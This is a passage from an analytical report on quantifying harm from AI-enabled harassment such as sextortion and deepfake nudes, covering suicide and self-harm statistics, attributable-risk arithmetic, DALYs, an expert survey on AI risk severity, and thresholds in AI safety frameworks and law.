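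The first figure is probably too low, because platforms submit most reports and may not know how a blackmailer made an image. The second is probably too high, because some of the deaths happened before image generators were widely available. Both calculations also assume that fake images are as dangerous as real ones. An analyst could defend a documented minimum of one death and a rough upper estimate of five since 2021 for this form of blackmail in NCMEC's data, as long as they state that the true number is unknown.

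### What inquests and death reviews record

Deaths after bullying are harder to count, because it is one of many things that may appear in a young person's history. Rodway and colleagues obtained information on 544 of the 595 UK deaths, mostly from recordings of inquests. Twenty-nine of the young people (5%) had been bullied online, 18 of them in the three months before they died. Sixteen of the 29 had also been bullied face to face, and 13 only online. (The paper's abstract gives the overlap as 67%, but 16 of 29 is 55%.)

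Sleap and colleagues analysed reviews of 91 children's deaths in England. At least 21 of the children (23%) had experienced bullying, but fewer than five had experienced cyberbullying. Reviewers noted sexting in five cases. The report does not record whether anyone had shared or threatened to share the images, so these five cases are not a count of image-based abuse.

These figures are too low if investigators did not look for online abuse. In 378 of the 544 UK cases, investigators had not searched the young person's devices, someone had recently deleted the history, or the records did not mention the relevant online experiences. If online bullying had been as common in those cases as in the other 166, the overall share would be 17% instead of 5%. That is an upper limit, since many of the 166 are in that group because their records mentioned something harmful online.

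*Online harms?* covers deaths from 2014 to 2016, before AI image generators were available to the public, and the English reviews cover deaths up to early 2020. An inquest in 2026 might find that someone was harassed with a sexual deepfake rather than the cruel messages found in earlier cases. But investigators would have to ask about it, and relatives who had never seen the image could not tell them.

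American records have similar gaps. Ananthasubramaniam and colleagues analysed National Violent Death Reporting System summaries of 29,124 deaths among people aged 10 to 24 between 2013 and 2022. This federal database has no standard field for online harassment, so the summaries mention it only if somebody chose to include it. The researchers conclude that what the summaries mention is probably relevant, but much is missing. Summaries also tend to be shorter for males, who are the main targets of financial sextortion. Mezuk, Kalesnikava and colleagues (2021), in *Not discussed*, warn of information bias in the same records.

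When researchers look for bullying systematically, they find more of it. *The role of bullying victimization in youth suicide*, a scoping review, found bullying in 29% to 55% of cases when studies assessed it systematically, compared with 23% in the English reviews. The scoping review also describes bullying as part of a wider pattern of adversity, and as an immediate trigger in only a limited number of cases.

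The opposite mistake is to treat every recorded antecedent as a cause. Of the 91 children in the English reviews, 89% had adverse factors in more than one category and 56% in five or more. At least 62% had lost an important relationship, and 69% had household difficulties such as parental separation or a relative's mental illness. Sleap and colleagues recorded whether each factor was present, not how much it contributed. Rodway and colleagues likewise had no comparison group and state that their findings cannot establish causes.

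To estimate risk, the percentage of young people who died by suicide and had been cyberbullied has to be compared with the percentage among living teenagers. In the studies that Li and colleagues pooled, about 11% of pupils were cyberbullied. If 5% of the young people who died had been cyberbullied, the odds ratio for death would be about 0.5, which would suggest that cyberbullying is protective. If the figure were 17%, the odds ratio would be about 1.7. The first result is almost certainly due to incomplete records, and the second is an upper limit based on different definitions and age groups. The corrected odds ratio of 1.4 for suicide attempts lies between them.

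The share of deaths with a recorded antecedent can still produce an estimate, provided that the analyst discounts it for deaths that would have happened anyway:

share of deaths due to harassment = share of deaths with harassment recorded × (risk ratio − 1) ÷ risk ratio

With a risk ratio of 1.4, the second part is 0.29. If 5% to 17% of the roughly 200 suicides a year among people aged 10 to 19 in the UK involved online bullying, then about 3 to 10 of those deaths would not have happened without the bullying. The first method gives about 8 deaths for the same population, if 11% of 7.3 million young people are victims and bullying adds 1.0 death per 100,000 victims. The agreement supports the arithmetic, but both methods use the same risk ratio, and both would give zero if its true value were 1.0.

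National totals do not help much in detecting an effect of this size. QueerAF's *One in six children who died by suicide were LGBTQ+*, which uses the same national database, gives 647 child suicides in England between April 2019 and March 2025. That is an average of 108 a year, the same as the number for the first year. An annual total of 108 would vary by about 20 in either direction by chance. The stable average is therefore evidence against a large rise, but a few additional deaths a year would not be detectable, and the figures end before the surge in deepfakes in early 2026.

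### Why the timing of sextortion deaths matters

The evidence that sextortion contributes to suicide is stronger than the evidence that long-term bullying does, mainly because of how soon many of the deaths follow the threat. NCMEC reports that many of the teenagers who died did so within hours of being targeted.

Coincidence can explain very few of these deaths. If all 3.2 million American teenagers who had experienced sextortion had died by suicide at the national rate of 11.0 per 100,000 a year, about one would have died within a day of the first threat. If, say, 12 of the 36 known deaths came within a day, coincidence could account for them only if victims were already at about 12 times the average risk. Blackmailers may well reach a disproportionate number of lonely or depressed boys, but a difference that large seems unlikely.

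The same test is not informative for cyberbullying that lasts for months or years. About 800,000 young people in the UK are cyberbullied, and about 21 of them a year would die by suicide even if the bullying had no effect. That would be 64 deaths over three years, more than twice the 29 in which investigators recorded online bullying. Deaths during a long period of bullying would often happen by chance, and family difficulties or depression may have been present for just as long.

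The messages are also evidence, because in the reports that Coffren quotes, victims tell the blackmailer that the threats have made them want to die. Few deaths after bullying leave such a direct record. *Social media use of adolescents who died by suicide*, a psychological autopsy study (one based on interviews with people who knew the person), found that bereaved people saw a direct connection with social media only where there had been severe cyberbullying or victimisation. Their accounts are informative, but grieving people search for explanations, and they can find a cruel message more easily than a gradual change in mood.

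Coffren adds that most children who died after financial sextortion had no known mental health conditions or earlier suicidal thoughts, unlike other young people who die by suicide. But a lack of recorded illness is common among young people who die by suicide, so this is weaker evidence than it appears. In the English reviews, only 24% of the children had a diagnosed mental health condition, and about 45% had neither a confirmed condition nor any record of earlier thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Children's Hospital Association's *What Youth Suicide Data Tells Us About Prevention Gaps* (2026) places 21% of young Americans who died by suicide in a "hidden" group, mostly male, with no recorded risk factors. For another 29%, there was no information beyond the coroner's report of the death.

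A lack of known illness could also result from how NCMEC learns of cases. If a boy had a long history of depression, the police may be less inclined to search his phone for another explanation, and his death would not enter the count. Publicised cases are even less representative, since journalists are more likely to report the death of a popular athlete with no apparent troubles. This selection may partly explain why the boys Coffren describes are often athletes and high achievers with large social circles.

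The timing evidence therefore supports the view that sextortion contributed to many of these deaths, which probably would not have happened when they did without it. It is weaker evidence on whether some of the boys would have died later. Suicidal crises often pass, so many of the boys probably would have lived, but this is an inference from people in crisis generally.

This evidence alone does not justify conclusions about other kinds of AI-enabled harassment. Financial sextortion involves rapid threats, a deadline and a demand the victim often cannot meet. Coffren describes blackmailers who send dozens of messages in an hour. A deepfake that circulates among classmates may cause lasting shame without that pressure, but a faked image used for blackmail could put the victim under the same pressure as a real one.

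Some online groups also coerce children into hurting themselves. Coffren reports that these groups often choose children who are isolated, depressed or already harming themselves, and that 84% of the victims are girls. Analysts should count deaths after such coercion separately, as with self-harm that a blackmailer demands, and include them in an estimate of AI's harms only where AI made the content or helped the perpetrators reach the child.

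### Describing the estimate responsibly

The World Health Organization and Samaritans, a UK suicide-prevention charity, both publish guidance that discourages journalists from attributing a suicide to one cause. One reason is accuracy, since suicide is "rarely caused by one thing", as the psychiatrist Louis Appleby, who chairs the advisory group for England's suicide prevention strategy, writes in the foreword to the English report. The other is the risk of imitation, since people in a similar situation may come to see suicide as a normal or inevitable response. *Suicidality and Non-Suicidal Self-Injury*, a review of research on young Americans, lists imitation after highly publicised coverage among the antecedents of suicidal behaviour.

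Much official language about sextortion does not follow this advice. In its account of the FBI warning, for example, NPR Illinois wrote that the crimes "led to" the deaths. An analyst who uses these counts can say that the deaths followed sextortion, and explain separately why the timing suggests that sextortion contributed.

An estimate of additional deaths does not conflict with the guidance, because it describes a population and does not assign a cause to any individual death. Suppose a young person would have survived if either a bereavement or a blackmail threat had not occurred. The death then belongs in the estimates for both. The shares of deaths due to different causes can therefore add up to more than 100%, and a share due to harassment does not mean that family problems or illness played no part.

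A responsible estimate would be expressed as "additional deaths expected per 100,000 victims", with a range that includes zero, and would leave out names, methods and individual stories. It should also make clear that nearly all victims survive. Even among the 12,600 known victims of financial sextortion, who were probably at higher risk than the rest, about 99.9% did not die by suicide in the period the FBI counted. Many also find help. Where NCMEC knew who had made a public report of sextortion, 94% of the reports came from the child or a parent, and most came from the children themselves.

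## Calculating the extra harm, with a worked example

If deepfake nudes target 60,000 adolescents, the corrected odds ratios imply that about an extra 3,300 will self-harm and about an extra 600 will attempt suicide. The uncorrected ratios give 8,100 and 4,300. The number of victims affects the self-harm result more than any other input. For suicide attempts, the effect size matters more, because the data do not rule out an effect of zero.

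### From an odds ratio to a number of people

With *p* as the baseline risk, meaning the risk without the harassment, and OR as the odds ratio:

extra risk = (OR × *p*) ÷ (1 − *p* + OR × *p*) − *p*

The example uses a population of one million adolescents and assumes that 6% have been targets of deepfake nudes, the rate in Thorn's survey. The baselines come from Baldwin and colleagues' British twin study, in which 13.4% of young people had self-harmed and 3.8% had attempted suicide between the ages of 12 and 18. Thorn's rate covers deepfakes made at any time in the past, so it suits baselines that also accumulate over several years.

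For self-harm, with the corrected odds ratio of 1.50, the steps are:

1. Convert the baseline to odds: 0.134 ÷ 0.866 = 0.155.
2. Multiply by the odds ratio: 0.155 × 1.50 = 0.232.
3. Convert back to a risk: 0.232 ÷ 1.232 = 0.188.
4. Subtract the baseline: 0.188 − 0.134 = 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points.
5. Multiply by the number of victims: 60,000 × 0.0544 = about 3,300.

The same steps give the other results.

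| Outcome | Odds ratio | Risk among victims | Extra people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, uncorrected | 2.38 | 26.9% | 8,100 |
| Self-harm, corrected | 1.50 (1.18–1.91) | 18.8% | 3,300 (1,200 to 5,600) |
| Suicide attempt, uncorrected | 3.14 | 11.0% | 4,300 |
| Suicide attempt, corrected | 1.28 (0.83–1.98) | 4.8% | 600 (375 fewer to 2,100 more) |

The "375 fewer" comes from the part of the confidence interval below 1. The section on confounding replaces that part with no effect, and its central figure of 1.4 gives about 860 extra attempts instead of 600.

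### What the example borrows

The odds ratios are for one additional type of severe victimisation, not for deepfakes. If a fake nude counted as two types, the corrected odds ratio would be 2.25 and the estimated number of extra people who self-harm would be about 7,500. An image that the victim heard about but nobody else saw might not count as severe.

The baselines come from people born in 1994 and 1995, who had turned 18 before AI image generators existed. Self-harm may be more common now. If the baseline is instead the 18.8% that Marzecki and colleagues cite for UK adolescents, the estimate of extra self-harm rises to about 4,200.

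The example also uses the whole cohort's rates as the risk without harassment, although 35% of the cohort had suffered at least one type of severe victimisation. If each additional type multiplies the odds equally, the study's figures imply that, among those who had suffered none, about 6.9% self-harmed and about 1.0% attempted suicide. Using these baselines would lower the estimates to 1,900 extra people self-harming and 170 extra suicide attempts.

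Those lower figures are right only if the targets had suffered no other severe abuse. If they had suffered such abuse as often as adolescents in general, averaging over their different baselines gives about 2,800 extra people who self-harm and 530 who attempt suicide. The whole-cohort baseline is therefore an acceptable approximation when perpetrators choose targets roughly at random.

Finally, the 6% comes from one online survey of Americans, while the baselines are British.

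### Which input moves the answer most

The 6% may be too low for adolescents who grow up with these tools, since Thorn's respondents had had access for only about two years. If 3% of adolescents not yet targeted became targets in each of the six years from age 12 to 18, about 17% would have been targets by the end. About 9,100 extra people would then self-harm, nearly three times the original result.

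The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Low and high values | Extra people who self-harm | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adolescents targeted | 2% to 17% | 1,100 to 9,100 | 8.4 |
| Corrected odds ratio | 1.18 to 1.91 | 1,200 to 5,600 | 4.6 |
| Baseline risk of self-harm | 6.9% to 18.8% | 1,900 to 4,200 | 2.3 |

As a stress test, Steel's 36.3% would give about 19,700.

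For suicide attempts, a larger twin study would be more useful than a larger survey of deepfake prevalence. Even if we knew that prevalence was exactly 17%, the interval would run from about 1,000 fewer attempts to 5,800 more, so we still couldn't tell whether there are any extra attempts.

### Applying the share that AI adds

The 3,300 is the extra self-harm among all 60,000 victims, including those who would have been abused without AI. Multiplying it by the share of victims that AI adds gives the extra self-harm due to AI. With the central share of 60%, AI adds 36,000 victims, about 2,000 people who self-harm and about 360 who attempt suicide. The low and high shares of 30% and 87% give 1,000 and 2,800 extra people who self-harm.

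These figures leave out any harm that AI did to the other 24,000 people. If being deepfaked raised their risk of self-harm above that of the abuse that deepfakes replaced, each percentage point of increase would add 240 people.

Keeping the share as a separate factor lets readers who disagree with the 60% substitute their own number. It also prevents the common mistake of comparing one analyst's "harm of deepfakes" with another's "harm that AI adds". In this example, the first is two-thirds larger than the second, though both are based on the same evidence.

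### The population attributable fraction

The population attributable fraction is the share of all cases of an outcome that would not have occurred without the exposure. If *e* is the share of people exposed and RR is the risk ratio, then

attributable fraction = *e* × (RR − 1) ÷ (1 + *e* × (RR − 1))

In the example, *e* is 0.06 and the corrected risk ratio is 1.41, so the fraction is 2.4%. Dividing the 3,300 extra people by the roughly 137,300 in the million who would self-harm gives the same answer.

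The formula is exact only when there is no confounding. If vulnerable people are more likely to be harassed, using the formula with a corrected risk ratio gives a fraction that is too low. In the invented survey of 1,000 pupils near the start, 165 pupils self-harmed, and harassment caused 5 of those cases, or 3.0%. There were 30 cases among the harassed pupils, and 25 would have occurred anyway, so the corrected risk ratio was 1.2. With 10% of pupils harassed, the formula gives 2.0%. The version used earlier for deaths, which starts from the share of *cases* that were exposed, gives the correct 3.0%.

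Attributable fractions for different causes cannot simply be added. The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD) is an international project that estimates health losses from diseases and their causes. For example, its latest main paper, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), attributes 808 million years of lost health in 2023 to behavioural risks, 507 million to metabolic risks and 445 million to environmental and occupational risks. These add up to 1.76 billion, but the total for all the risks together is 1.27 billion, because many losses have causes in more than one group.

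The same would happen if an analyst calculated separate fractions for school bullying, cyberbullying and deepfakes and then added them. If two causes are independent and their effects multiply, the combined fraction is 1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*), so fractions of 30% and 20% combine to 44%, not 50%. School bullying and cyberbullying are far from independent, and one can lead to the other. If classmates begin to bully a girl at school after seeing a fake nude of her, part of the deepfake's effect runs through the school bullying. GBD researchers adjust for such chains in 165 of their risk–outcome pairs.

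### Disability-adjusted life years

Counts of people who self-harm are hard to compare with counts of deaths or cases of depression. The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) puts them on one scale, on which one DALY is one lost year of healthy life. It is the sum of two parts:

- Years lived with disability: the number of people with a condition multiplied by its disability weight, from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (equivalent to death).
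- Years of life lost: the number of deaths multiplied by the standard life expectancy at the age of death.

The weights come from surveys in which members of the public read descriptions of two people in ill health and chose the healthier one. Each description was at most 35 words long, according to *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* (2026). Dividing that paper's total DALYs by its total cases gives about 0.2 DALYs a year for an average case of major depression (47.5 million DALYs across 236 million cases) and about 0.12 for an average anxiety disorder. A death in the late teens accounts for roughly 70 DALYs, as many as 350 years of average major depression.

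This calculation applies the GBD approach to the million adolescents. At ages 15 to 19, major depression causes 851 DALYs per 100,000 people a year worldwide and anxiety disorders cause 924, so together they cause about 17,800 DALYs a year among a million adolescents. Suppose being targeted by a deepfake multiplies the risk of both by 1.5, a value taken from the self-harm results. If 6% are exposed, the attributable fraction is 2.9%, or about 520 DALYs a year.

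That assumes the effect lasts for as long as the person remains an adolescent. The quasi-experimental studies of bullying found that most of the effect on symptoms faded, so a better assumption may be that 3% of adolescents learn of a deepfake each year and suffer the effect for six months, which gives about 130 DALYs. The central estimate of deaths from the previous section, for 30,000 victims in a year, adds another 20 to 90. On these assumptions, depression and anxiety account for more of the burden than deaths do, and the deaths figure could be zero.

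DALYs leave out much of what victims describe. Someone who feels ashamed for months or has suicidal thoughts, but has no diagnosable disorder, adds nothing to the total for mental disorders. DALYs also don't distinguish health lost to misfortune from health lost to deliberate abuse, a difference many people would consider relevant to how serious the loss is. They are best reported alongside the number of people affected.

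### How the Global Burden of Disease study treats bullying

Bullying victimisation is one of the GBD's 88 risk factors, grouped with sexual violence against children. None is specific to online harassment or image-based abuse. For each factor, researchers estimate how common exposure is and how much it raises the risk of each outcome, then compare the current burden with what it would be at the lowest possible exposure.

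In the 2023 release, the exposure score for bullying was 5.0 (uncertainty interval 2.5 to 9.2), down from 6.3 in 2010. The score combines how many people are exposed with how harmful the exposure is, so a score of 5.0 does not mean that 5% of children are bullied. Bullying was not among the 25 leading risks, the 25th of which accounted for 0.8% of all DALYs. Sexual violence against children ranked 19th, with 1.1%.

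The outcomes that the GBD attributes to bullying matter more than the ranking. In the 2019 release, these were anxiety disorders and major depression, and *Global trends and regional differences in the burden of anxiety disorders* covers both. *Global, regional and national burden of anxiety disorders from 1990 to 2019* attributes 2.03 million DALYs from anxiety disorders to bullying, or 7.1% of the burden of those disorders (interval 2.2% to 14.4%). The 2023 release added 50 pairs of risks and outcomes across all the risk factors, so an analyst should check its appendix to see whether the outcomes for bullying changed.

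The burden attributed to bullying covers only those two outcomes, so it includes no suicides. The GBD classifies deaths from self-harm as injuries, and anorexia is the only mental disorder to which it assigns deaths. If bullying leads to depression and the depression contributes to a suicide, the years lived with depression count towards bullying but the years of life lost do not.

Other researchers would include more outcomes. Moore, Norman and colleagues (2017), in *Consequences of bullying victimization in childhood and adolescence*, pooled population studies and found odds ratios of 1.75 for self-injury without suicidal intent and 2.13 for suicide attempts. They graded the evidence that bullying causes both as convincing. But they searched for studies only up to February 2015, before the British twin results showed how much of the association had other causes. Leaving out self-harm probably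 understates the burden of bullying, but the case for adding suicide attempts is weaker.

For many pairs of risks and outcomes, GBD researchers calculate a "burden of proof" estimate, which is stricter than a pooled average because it sits near the bottom of the range that allows for disagreement between studies. John and colleagues' pooled odds ratio for self-harm after cyberbullying would fare poorly by this standard, since its prediction interval starts at about 0.6.

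National estimates of the harm from bullying are a useful check on any figure for AI-enabled harassment. *The contribution of bullying victimisation to the burden of anxiety* attributes 10.8% of Australia's burden of depressive disorders and 7.8% of its burden of anxiety disorders to bullying. Together these come to 30,656 DALYs, or 0.52% of all DALYs in the country. If half of the extra risk were due to confounding, the two fractions would fall to about 5.7% and 4.1%. An estimate that attributes a larger share of depression to deepfakes alone than to bullying needs a good explanation, because deepfakes affect fewer young people.

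### Common mistakes in finished estimates

| Mistake | What it does | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Treating an odds ratio as a risk ratio | Raises the uncorrected self-harm figure from 8,100 to 11,100 and the corrected one from 3,300 to 4,000 | The risk given for victims is exactly the baseline multiplied by a published odds ratio |
| Counting one person under several outcomes | In the British study, 388 people accounted for 625 reports of ideation, self-harm or attempts | The number of "people harmed" is the sum of the separate outcomes |
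| Counting one person under several kinds of abuse | Adds together victims of deepfakes and sextortion, though some are victims of both | The total has no deduction for overlap |
| Multiplying upper bounds together | Produces a range far wider than the evidence supports | The top of the range is the product of the highest value of every input |

The last mistake is to combine all the highest or all the lowest inputs to set the range, which can look cautious but makes the range too wide. For the self-harm that AI adds, the highest values used here are 11% of adolescents targeted, an extra risk of 9.4 percentage points and an AI share of 87%, which together give about 9,000 people per million adolescents. The lowest values are 2%, 2.0 points and 30%, which give about 120. If each input had a 1-in-40 chance of exceeding its upper value, and the errors were independent, the chance of all three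 doing so would be about 1 in 64,000.

Combining the uncertainties on a logarithmic scale gives a better range. This means dividing each input's high value by its central value, taking the logarithm of each ratio, squaring the logarithms and adding them, then taking the square root of the sum and converting it back from logarithms. Here this gives a factor of about 2.5, so the upper limit is about 4,800 instead of 9,000. The central estimate is 2,000, and the same method gives a lower limit of about 380. A simulation that draws each input at random thousands of times would be more accurate, and would also allow for related errors. For example, a survey that defines deepfakes loosely raises the estimated number of victims and lowers the estimated average harm to each.

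## How AI risk frameworks rank severity

The same AI-enabled harassment can rank anywhere from "minor" to "severe", depending on the framework and how an analyst interprets it. The most detailed recent scale of AI harms omits psychological harm and measures deaths much more precisely than injuries. Laws and company policies on catastrophic AI risk leave out nearly all harassment because they concern single events with many victims. The same abuse counts as serious under human rights standards and online safety law, which start from what happens to each victim.

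### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

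For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that companies and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The researchers then scored the levels from 1 to 5 and averaged the scores, weighting each by the percentage the experts gave it. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a web page from the research group that ran the study, gives an example in which experts put 20% on negligible, 30% on minor, 30% on substantial, 15% on severe and 5% on catastrophic, for an expected severity of 2.55.

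Under business as usual, three risks tied for the highest score, 3.49: dangerous capabilities (such as deception or weapons design), competition between developers, and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralisation scored 3.47 and false information 3.44. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

The scale describes each level in ten areas of harm. The four most relevant to harassment are below.

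| Level | Physical harm | Toxic or malicious content | Human and civil rights | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | At most moderately offensive content | At most limited restrictions | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | Hate speech, or false claims reaching thousands | Serious restrictions on thousands of people | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
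| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | Targeted harassment or incitement to violence affecting thousands | Major violations affecting thousands | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | Large coordinated attacks, mass radicalisation | Systematic violations affecting hundreds of thousands to millions | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
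| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Breakdown of society, or of shared truth and trust | Global human rights catastrophe | Total surveillance, or global loss of privacy |

The other six areas are infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, differential treatment and democratic norms. Psychological harm is not among the ten, although the researchers write in their supplement that they wanted a scale covering physical, financial, psychological and societal harm. Depression, fear, shame and suicidal ideation therefore have no column of their own, and self-harm counts only as a physical injury.

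### A thousand cases of self-harm on this scale

Physical injuries without deaths count as "minor" however many people are injured, so a thousand separate cases of nonfatal self-harm would get the same rating as one serious injury, and a single death would get a higher one. One expert in the survey reasoned the same way about a different problem, giving no weight to minor harm because suicides had already followed conversations with chatbots.

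The word "casualties" is ambiguous because in ordinary use it includes the injured. An expert who read it that way could rate a thousand cases of self-harm as "mass casualties", two levels higher. Saeri and colleagues probably meant deaths, since the level below specifies no loss of life.

Financial losses work differently, because small losses to separate people add up. The catastrophic level starts at $100 billion, and several experts wrote of a threshold of $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over the five years. One of them judged that AI-enabled scams had already passed it, though no single scam comes near that figure. If treating each case of self-harm cost $1,000 (an invented figure), a thousand cases would cost $1 million, the point at which a financial loss becomes "substantial", and the treatment costs would rank as more severe than the injuries themselves.

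According to MIT FutureTech, the researchers told experts to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. The rating for sexual deepfakes therefore depends on which kinds of harm an expert considers. The table applies the scale to UNICEF's estimate that 1.11 million children in nine countries had been targets of such deepfakes within a year.

| How the expert classifies the harm | Level |
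|---|---|
| Injuries from self-harm, no deaths | 2 Minor |
| Targeted harassment affecting thousands | 3 Substantial |
| Between 1 and 99 deaths | 3 Substantial |
| A privacy breach affecting more than 1 million people | 4 Severe |
| Systematic rights violations affecting hundreds of thousands | 4 Severe |

The last two rows are debatable. A fake image reveals no true information about the person, although the perpetrator does misuse a real photograph. "Systematic" suggests action by a government or organisation, not by thousands of teenagers acting separately.

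Deaths give an equally wide range. The central estimates in earlier sections were 18 added victims per 1,000 teenagers a year and 4.2 additional suicides per 100,000 victims at American rates. Among the roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17, those rates imply about 16 additional deaths a year, or 79 over five years, which counts as "substantial". Including other countries would raise the total above 99, which counts as "severe". The high estimates give about 1,050 deaths in the United States alone, also "severe", while the low estimate is zero, so only injuries would count. The American figures are somewhat too high because the suicide rate behind them covers ages 10 to 24. On this scale, the ranking depends on deaths, for which the evidence is weakest.

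### Where the survey put sexual images

The survey had no category for harassment or image-based abuse. Its definition of "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" lists "creating humiliating or sexual imagery" last, after plagiarism and impersonation for money. The definition also includes blackmail, so sextortion belongs there too. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's summary page, also lists sexual imagery under this heading.

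Other forms of the abuse belong in other categories. "Exposure to toxic content" covers hate speech, abusive material and child sexual abuse material, so an expert could reasonably put a sexual deepfake of a 15-year-old in either category. The toxic content category fits awkwardly, though, because its definition concerns users whom AI exposes to harmful material, and the person in a deepfake may never have used the tool or seen the picture.

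The fraud category is not among the five risks with the highest expected severity, so it scored no higher than 3.44. It is also not among the five that experts most often chose as a top concern. Between 21.6% and 26.8% of the experts chose each of those five, which were weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, disinformation, loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities.

Even a high score would say little about sexual deepfakes, judging by the experts' written reasons. Saeri and colleagues published five comments on the fraud category:

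- Financial scams already exceed the catastrophic threshold.
- Regulators are no more responsible for AI fraud than judges are for crime.
- AI tools are making it easier to become a cybercriminal.
- Criminals could manipulate someone with access to a hospital or power grid, and people could be physically hurt.
- Chief executives and ministers will regularly fall for personalised scams.

None of the five comments mentions sexual images or blackmail. Sexual images were probably not prominent in the experts' thinking, because the researchers chose comments partly for reflecting views that several experts shared, though unpublished comments may have mentioned such images. The closest reference is under toxic content, where one expert wrote about how realistic pornographic or illegal material made from real people's images affects those people.

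The survey's fraud score doesn't show how experts rate AI-enabled harassment. Ninety-three experts said they had expertise in the fraud category, and most were probably thinking about financial harm when they rated it.

### How far the rankings can be compared

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between areas of harm are weak. Deciding how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression, for example, requires difficult judgements. Harms at the same severity level may not be equally bad, and the researchers suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to the 1 million that shares its level. Experts may also have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss, and may have found a security disaster easier to picture than gradual social change. The researchers conclude that "direct comparisons across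 risks should be made with care".

They also caution that the panel's experts rated only the risks they knew about, and that people who specialise in a risk may worry about it more than others do. Some experts volunteered for the survey, which may have attracted people who were already concerned. The percentages are averages of the experts' opinions and not measured frequencies.

Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence, ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth by expected severity. Saeri and colleagues say the gap may reflect the prominence of risks outside an expert's own field, or concerns that the scale does not fully capture. The scale could undervalue harassment for the second reason, since harassment also mainly affects people's wellbeing.

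Averaging the levels is also a problem because it assumes that each step is equally large. A risk that was certain to cause "substantial" harm would score 3.0, and so would a risk with an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic. If experts had been certain that harassment would cause substantial harm and nothing worse, it would have scored only half a point below the most severe risks in the survey. It would have ranked last by chance of catastrophe, at 0%, because every other risk had at least a 5% chance even with precautions in place. Anyone who quotes the survey should say whether they are ranking risks by average score or by chance of catastrophe.

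### Classifying incidents and ranking without numbers

The Delphi researchers adapted their scale from two earlier schemes. Hoffmann and Frase's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023) sets out the AI Harm Framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The framework counts an incident as AI harm only if someone or something was harmed and an analyst can link the harm directly to the behaviour of an AI system. Simon Mylius's *Harm Severity Scales* (2024) grades how bad a harm is. Mylius also co-authored the Delphi study.

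The CSET test suits a misdiagnosis or a car crash better than self-harm after harassment. In the worked example in the previous section, about 11,300 of 60,000 deepfake victims would self-harm, and about 8,000 of them would have done so anyway. That leaves about 3,300 extra cases, but nobody could identify which ones they were. An analyst who accepted every case would count more than three times that number, while one who insisted on a direct link in each might count none.

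Mylius's scales raise the different question of whether to grade the cases separately or together. With the levels as Saeri and colleagues adapted them, a thousand non-fatal cases would be either a thousand minor incidents or one minor harm, so the number of cases would not affect the grade.

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) rank harms from less to more severe without assigning numbers. They argue that precise scores are often arbitrary, and cite evidence that curators of an AI incident database rated the severity of the same incident differently. They apply their method to incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies, using annotations meant to represent the people affected as well as experts.

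Vei and colleagues use a variation on the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, to measure how concentrated the cases in a category of harm are at particular levels of severity. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and they conclude that these are the most urgent to address. They report that the ranking stayed stable when they changed the order of severity or added errors to the annotations.

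Ranking by order improves on averaging because it doesn't assume that every step on a scale is equally large. But an ordinary Gini coefficient does not change if every group grows by the same factor, so ten cases of self-harm and a thousand with the same mix of severity would get the same score. The method would help compare the typical severity of two kinds of abuse, but estimating total harm would still require a count of victims.

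The data are also limited, because a repository contains only incidents that somebody noticed and connected with AI. If a thousand pupils harmed themselves privately, and their schools and parents never knew about the images, those cases would not appear in it.

### Thresholds for single large events

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies committed to defining thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. The resulting company frameworks and the laws that followed focus on a few very large harms.

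| Document | How large the harm must be | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | "Severe" harm, with no fixed number | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control |
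| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes by unsupervised AI, AI that escapes its developer's control |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, safety and security chapter (July 2025) | No fixed number, but the effects must be able to spread at scale | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation |

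Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, similarly gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as an example of catastrophe. Companies revise these documents often, so an analyst should cite the version and date.

SB 53 has the most precise test, and it shows why harm to many separate victims can fall below such thresholds. Suppose that thousands of perpetrators, acting at different times, make sexual deepfakes of 60,000 adolescents, and that 600 more of those adolescents attempt suicide as a result. That is 12 times the law's threshold of 50 people, but no single incident involves more than 50 serious injuries. In the Iowa case, a single group of boys made fake nudes of about 50 classmates. Even if every one of those classmates had been seriously injured, the number might not have exceeded 50.

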